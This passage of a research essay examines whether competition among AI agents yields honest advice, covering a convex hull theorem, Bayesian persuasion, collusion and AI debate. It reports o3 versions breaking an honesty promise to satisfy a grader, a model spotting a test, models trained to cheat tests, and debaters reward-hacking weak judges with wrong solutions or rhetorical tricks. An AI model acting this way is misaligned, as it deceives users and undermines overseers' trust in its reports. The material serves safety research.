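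Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

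| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | If the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely in both directions. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on 14 sets of coding tasks where the conflict was only about style, such as the type of quotation marks. The effect was similar in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whose average shift toward the grader's preference grew from 33 points to 86 after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

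The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated an openly stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

The promise-breaking results come from unreleased versions of a single model, o3, and the invented documents may have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Still, the difference between the two copies is hard to explain unless beliefs about the grader influenced the model's choice.

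Højmark and colleagues used an automated grader and no rivals, so this behavior doesn't require competition. The lower figure of 9% is encouraging for an arena whose judges reward honesty and can recognize it. But a model that follows its judges will also follow them when they are wrong, or when it believes they reward something other than honesty.

### How to test rivalry itself

None of these experiments compared agents trained with a rival to agents trained without one. In El and Zou's training, the competing pitches came from the same model, much as when developers train chatbots on pairs of answers, which is the usual practice. In Ying and colleagues' contests, only one of the two bidders revised its strategy. Ma and colleagues changed only the instructions. So no experiment had both sides keep training against each other's latest version, as happens between developers on Chatbot Arena.

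A fair test would give three groups the same starting model, products and judges. In the first group, judges would rate each pitch by itself, and the model would learn from its highest-rated pitches. In the second, each model would learn from its wins against a rival that was also learning. In the third, the model would learn from its own pitches picked at random, because training a model on its own writing might affect its honesty even if approval played no part in choosing that writing.

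The researchers would then have to compare versions from the first two groups that were equally persuasive. Otherwise, the competing models might be less accurate only because they had learned to persuade faster, which would be evidence that persuasiveness, rather than rivalry, reduces accuracy.

The test would also need about 36,000 pitches per group, instead of El and Zou's 1,024, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60%. That seems feasible, since all of El and Zou's training and text generation took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor.

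Competition could improve honesty, because competitors have a reason to expose each other's false claims. A theorem also gives conditions under which competition between misaligned agents serves the user. But letting bidders question each other didn't help much in the one experiment here that tried it. When their instructions didn't mention deception, the first bidders still made a false claim in 80% to 92% of sessions, though the client had no way to find out which bidder was telling the truth.

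## A theorem on when competition between misaligned agents serves the user

Advisers with different biases can be more useful together than any one of them alone. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, several AIs know things that the user doesn't, and each tries to steer the user's decision toward its own goal. Under certain conditions, the user does about as well as they would with a single AI that shares the user's goal exactly.

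### The convex hull condition

A utility function assigns a number to every combination of a decision and a state of the world, and higher numbers mean better outcomes for whoever has that function. In Collina and colleagues' medical example, a doctor asks AIs how to treat a patient. The decision is the treatment, and the state of the world is the patient's condition.

The convex hull of several utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points on a sheet of paper, it would be the line between them, and for three points, the triangle. The theorem requires the user's utility function to lie in or near the convex hull of the AIs' utility functions. In symbols, there must be weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

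|w_1 U_1(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every decision a and state y. Here U_i is the utility of AI number i, u is the user's utility, and ε is the largest remaining error. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

Suppose two advisers both value healing, but rival drug companies sponsor them. Each adviser gains 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and loses 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. The table shows a patient who would do best without either drug.

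| Treatment | Healing (the doctor's utility) | Adviser A | Adviser B | Average of A and B | Average if both also gain 0.2 from any drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No drug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Adviser A prefers drug A, and adviser B is indifferent between drug B and no drug. Their biases cancel in the average, which equals the healing value, so ε is 0.

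In the last column, both advisers also gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. Drug A now has the highest average. No choice of weights can remove this bonus, because both utility functions contain it. The best constant, −0.1, makes the average 0.1 too high for the drugs and 0.1 too low for no drug, so ε is 0.1.

### Three guarantees

All three results concern Nash equilibria, where no AI gains by changing only its own behavior. Each AI first commits to a way of responding, much as a developer does by releasing a trained model. The user then learns how each AI responds and makes the best use of it.

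| What the user does | Further assumptions | What the user gets in every equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consults all the AIs and takes the best decision | An AI with the user's own goal could let the user learn the best decision | At most 2ε less than with that AI |
| Consults all the AIs, honestly reports expectations, and usually but not always takes the option that looks best | What the user knows adds less if one already knows what the AIs know | At most 2ε less than with full information, minus terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices |
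| Tests all the AIs and relies only on the best one | None | At most 2ε less than with an AI that shares the user's goal |

To see why the guarantee in the first row holds, suppose that one AI switches to telling the doctor everything relevant. The doctor then makes the best decision, whatever the other AIs say and whichever AI switched. In an equilibrium, no AI gains from making this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise. That average matches the doctor's utility to within ε both before and after the switch. The switch therefore raises the doctor's utility by at most 2ε, so the doctor's utility in the equilibrium was already within 2ε of the best possible.

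Suppose the doctor currently gives drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%, while honest advice would lead to an even split and raise average healing by 0.1. Adviser A would gain 0.1 from the better healing but lose 0.12 from the change in prescriptions, so it doesn't switch to honest advice. Adviser B would gain from both, 0.22 in total, so it switches. The prescription effects cancel, so the two advisers' net changes add up to 0.2, twice the gain in healing. At least one adviser therefore always has a reason to switch when the advice could be better.

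The guarantee in the second row requires less of the user's reasoning but is far from practical. With three possible treatments, its formula requires more than 10^25 rounds of conversation to keep the terms other than 2ε below 0.2. Real conversations might do well in far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Biases that cancel are not enough to serve the user if the AIs ignore each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted, and 0 for any acquittal. The defense attorney gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted, and 0 for any conviction. The judge's utility is exactly the sum of the two lawyers' utilities.

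Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, no more than from always convicting. With full information, it would be 2. Once the lawyers react to each other, the prosecutor gains by exposing the guilty defendants the defense was hiding. The theorem therefore relies on agents adapting strategically to each other, which also causes trouble in many arenas.

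### Testing every agent and choosing one

The game in the table's last row most resembles an arena. The user works out how much each AI would be worth as the only adviser, picks the most valuable one and ignores the rest. The user's actions still affect the payoffs of the AIs that weren't picked, just as a drug company loses when doctors prescribe a rival's drug.

This game needs no assumption about what an honest AI could teach the user. If the user's utility were more than 2ε below the value of an AI that shares the user's goal, any competing AI could copy that AI's behavior and be picked. The outcome would be the same whichever competitor switched, and the averaging argument shows that at least one would gain by switching.

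One of the utility tables from Collina and colleagues' simulations illustrates the process. It has three equally likely states, each with a different best decision, worth 0.92 to the user. A safe option is worth 0.78 in every state. AI 1 prefers the best decision in state 1 but the safe option in the other two. AI 2 prefers the best decision only in state 2, and AI 3 only in state 3. Suppose the user follows the AI whose recommendations are worth the most to them.

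| Offer | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 1's favorite policy | Best | Safe | Safe | 0.83 |
| AI 2's counteroffer | Best | Best | Safe | 0.87 |
| AI 3's counteroffer | Best | Best | Best | 0.92 |

AI 2 raises its own utility from 0.50 to 0.58 with its counteroffer, and AI 3 then raises its own from 0.30 to 0.38. No AI can outbid the last offer, so the user gets perfect advice, even though each AI alone would have given worse advice.

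The shared bonus for drugs can prevent this. Suppose that 30% of patients need drug A, 30% need drug B and 40% are mild cases. The right drug has a healing value of 0.9. A mild case scores 0.6 without a drug and 0.5 with either one. Honest advice is worth 0.78 to the doctor on average, and advice that puts every mild case on a drug is worth 0.74. If the advisers gain 0.2 from any drug, no matter whose it is, both prefer to medicate the mild cases, since 0.5 + 0.2 is more than 0.6. Neither has a reason to offer better advice, so the doctor's average can stay at 0.74.

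But if each adviser also favors its own sponsor's drug, they undercut each other. An adviser can copy the current policy but stop recommending a drug for a few of the mild cases who still get one, and recommend its own drug for the others. The doctor switches to this adviser, which gains sales while giving up very few. The undercutting can continue until no mild case gets a drug. This rivalry leads to better advice than the theorem's guarantee, which at ε = 0.1 is only that the doctor comes within 0.2 of honest advice.

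Entrants in an arena often want only to win. If the evaluator can measure each entry's true value, wanting to win is enough to make equally capable entrants offer their best work, and the convex hull condition isn't needed. The condition matters when entrants also want to influence what users do, as a drug company or a political party might.

### Competing persuaders in economics

The theorem extends an economic model called Bayesian persuasion. In that model, an informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the right conclusions from each message.

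A single biased AI can make its advice worthless, even to a perfectly rational user. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyzes a user who guesses yes-or-no facts while an AI tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Suppose a fact is true 30% of the time. Without advice, the user always guesses "no" and is right 70% of the time. The AI's best strategy is to say "yes" whenever the fact is true and in three sevenths of the other cases. A "yes" is then right half the time, just often enough for the user to follow it. The user now guesses "yes" 60% of the time and is still right 70% of the time. If the facts are related, the AI's best strategy may help the user, but it can never raise the number of correct guesses by more than half.

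The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied receivers who get information from several senders. According to Yachbes and Tardos, the two economists found conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, adding senders can't reduce the information revealed, but later work found that this result depends on the model's assumptions.

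Hearing from everyone can be worse than choosing one adviser, as Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, showed. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Two experts each have a small chance of being unbiased, and otherwise always want the policy adopted. If that chance is 10%, the policymaker decides correctly in these shares of cases:

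| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| One expert | 55% |
| Two experts, and the policymaker may hear both | As low as 59.5% |
| Two experts, and the policymaker picks one after seeing how each would advise | 100% |

A biased expert loses little by recommending the policy every time if the policymaker hears both experts, but if only one will be heard, each can gain by promising slightly more honest advice than the other. The result fails if both experts are certain to be biased, because they then want the same thing and have no reason to compete on honesty. Collina and colleagues' result requires the AIs' biases to cancel out, but it doesn't require any AI to have a chance of sharing the user's goal.

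A receiver might also encourage honesty by sometimes choosing at random. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) presents a proof that a receiver can make honesty an equilibrium for competing senders this way and still get the highest possible payoff.

### Whether the biases of real models cancel

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on three datasets. For the first, they had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person and judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and they treated these judgments as the user's. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the instructions in 100 ways, and each wording served as a slightly misaligned AI. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single AI's. For movie ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the user's utility came from real people, the reduction was 75%.

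Squared errors exaggerate the improvement. The typical error fell by about 31% for ETHICS and by half for MovieLens. The theorem also depends on the largest error over all decisions and states, not the average.

In the MovieLens test, weighting all the AIs equally gave a worse match than the best single AI. If their errors had been independent and centered on zero, the equal average should have done very well. For example, with three treatments and ten medical conditions, 355 such AIs would have a 95% chance of bringing ε down to 0.1 or less. The rewordings evidently shared some biases, which careful weighting could reduce but adding more AIs at equal weights could not.

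The third test used American opinion polls. Collina and colleagues compared the answers of nine language models with those of 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys. The best weighted combination of models again matched people better than the best single model. This is the most realistic of the three tests because it used different models rather than rewordings of one prompt. But a model's answer to a poll is weak evidence of what its developer wants users to do.

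To test the theorem's conclusion, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of simplified versions of the game in which the user picks one AI. They used two invented utility tables and one built from MovieLens, with up to six AIs. The user's utility was usually above the theorem's guarantee, sometimes equal to it, and never below it. Adding a second AI usually brought a significant gain. These simulations illustrate the proof, but they don't show whether real developers would reach an equilibrium. As Yachbes and Tardos note, even finding one sender's best response to the others can be computationally intractable.

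### When judges see only how convincing an answer is

The theorem's weakest assumption in an arena is that the user can measure true value. Suppose the doctor can't see how patients fare and compares advisers by how sensible their explanations sound. An adviser that medicates mild cases is worth 0.74, but its confident explanations make it seem worth 0.80. The doctor picks it over an honest adviser worth 0.78, so no adviser gains by becoming honest, and the proof's central step fails.

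The proof still holds if the user makes limited mistakes. If the user misjudges each AI's value by at most η, they will still pick an AI that becomes honest whenever the advice they are getting is worth more than 2η less than honest advice. The user's loss is therefore at most 2ε or 2η, whichever is larger. With η at 0.05 and ε at 0, the doctor loses at most 0.1. But η must be at least as large as the error caused by the most misleading entry anyone could submit, and entrants who learn what judges like can keep increasing that error.

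Measuring results instead of impressions would restore the guarantee, though it takes time. The doctor would need outcomes for about 300 randomly assigned patients per adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.78 and 0.74 at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller improvements require many more patients, so undercutting would stop once the next improvement was too small for the doctor to detect.

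The assumption that agents have different biases also becomes less plausible when they all compete for the same judges. A drug company's bias may cancel a rival's, but all entrants share an incentive to sound convincing. They also become more alike when they copy each other. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes conditions under which every platform in a market adopts the same model.

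Judges may also share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors within panels of identical AI judges were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97, and that mixing model families didn't make the errors independent. At a correlation of 0.7, a panel of nine judges reduces random error only as much as 1.4 independent judges would. Adding judges would therefore do little to stop a trick that works on one of them.

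Commitment can fail even when judges measure value perfectly. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena differed from the model that people could download. Developers also update their models and change the models' instructions after testing. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which two experts advise a regulator and are better off if nobody can hold them to their promises. With binding promises, the regulator always makes the right decision, and each expert gets the outcome it wants 40% of the time. Without them, the experts may reveal nothing useful, and each then gets the outcome it wants half the time.

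The theorem also considers only what one AI can gain by acting alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the medical example without the shared bonus, the advisers have nothing to gain by colluding, because their utilities add up to twice the healing value, which honest advice already maximizes. With the bonus, they could agree to split the mild cases and stop undercutting each other. Each would then get an average of 0.7 from a mild case instead of 0.6. In pricing experiments, language models have kept prices high without exchanging messages, so the advisers might not need an explicit agreement.

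### One agent for many users

The original theorem covers only one user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users with different goals. A version of the convex hull condition still protects everyone if providers can treat each user differently, but it isn't enough if each provider must offer the same AI to all users, as an arena entrant usually does.

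The counterexample has two providers and two users. Each user is asked which of ten possibilities is true and gets 0.9 for a correct answer or 0.1 for not answering. A blind guess earns 0.09 on average, so a user without information doesn't answer. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 doesn't answer. Provider 2's preferences are the reverse.

If both providers reveal nothing, each gets 2/3. A provider that made the truth public would get only 1/3, so neither reveals it, and each user gets 0.1. With private advice, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2, and each user would get 0.9.

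A stricter condition can protect users who share one AI. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities, so that no provider benefits from keeping a user ignorant. The providers must also be able to reveal what they know, or meet other technical conditions. In the poll data, the errors for this stricter condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one.

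### Debate as a way to help the judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another form of competition, meant to improve the judge's information instead of assuming that it is good. Two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

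The convex hull theorem doesn't cover this game because one debater's win is the other's loss. With equal weights, their average utility is the same whoever wins, so it carries no information about the truth. Any other weights favor one debater. Honesty therefore has to come from the judge's ability to recognize a successful refutation.

Some evidence suggests that people can do this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics across five experiments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, didn't help, and the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's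 accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

But debaters can also win votes with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

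Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect than those they tested. But entrants in an arena also keep the tricks that work, so the selected ones are a reasonable guide to what judges would face. If both sides used them equally well, the effects might cancel, but the judge would still have to separate the evidence from the tricks.

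Training can teach a model to exploit these weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on math problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell even as its reward rose. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts raised accuracy to 77.3%.

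The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, its criticisms became much longer, and it won almost every time because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The limit restored the balance but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.
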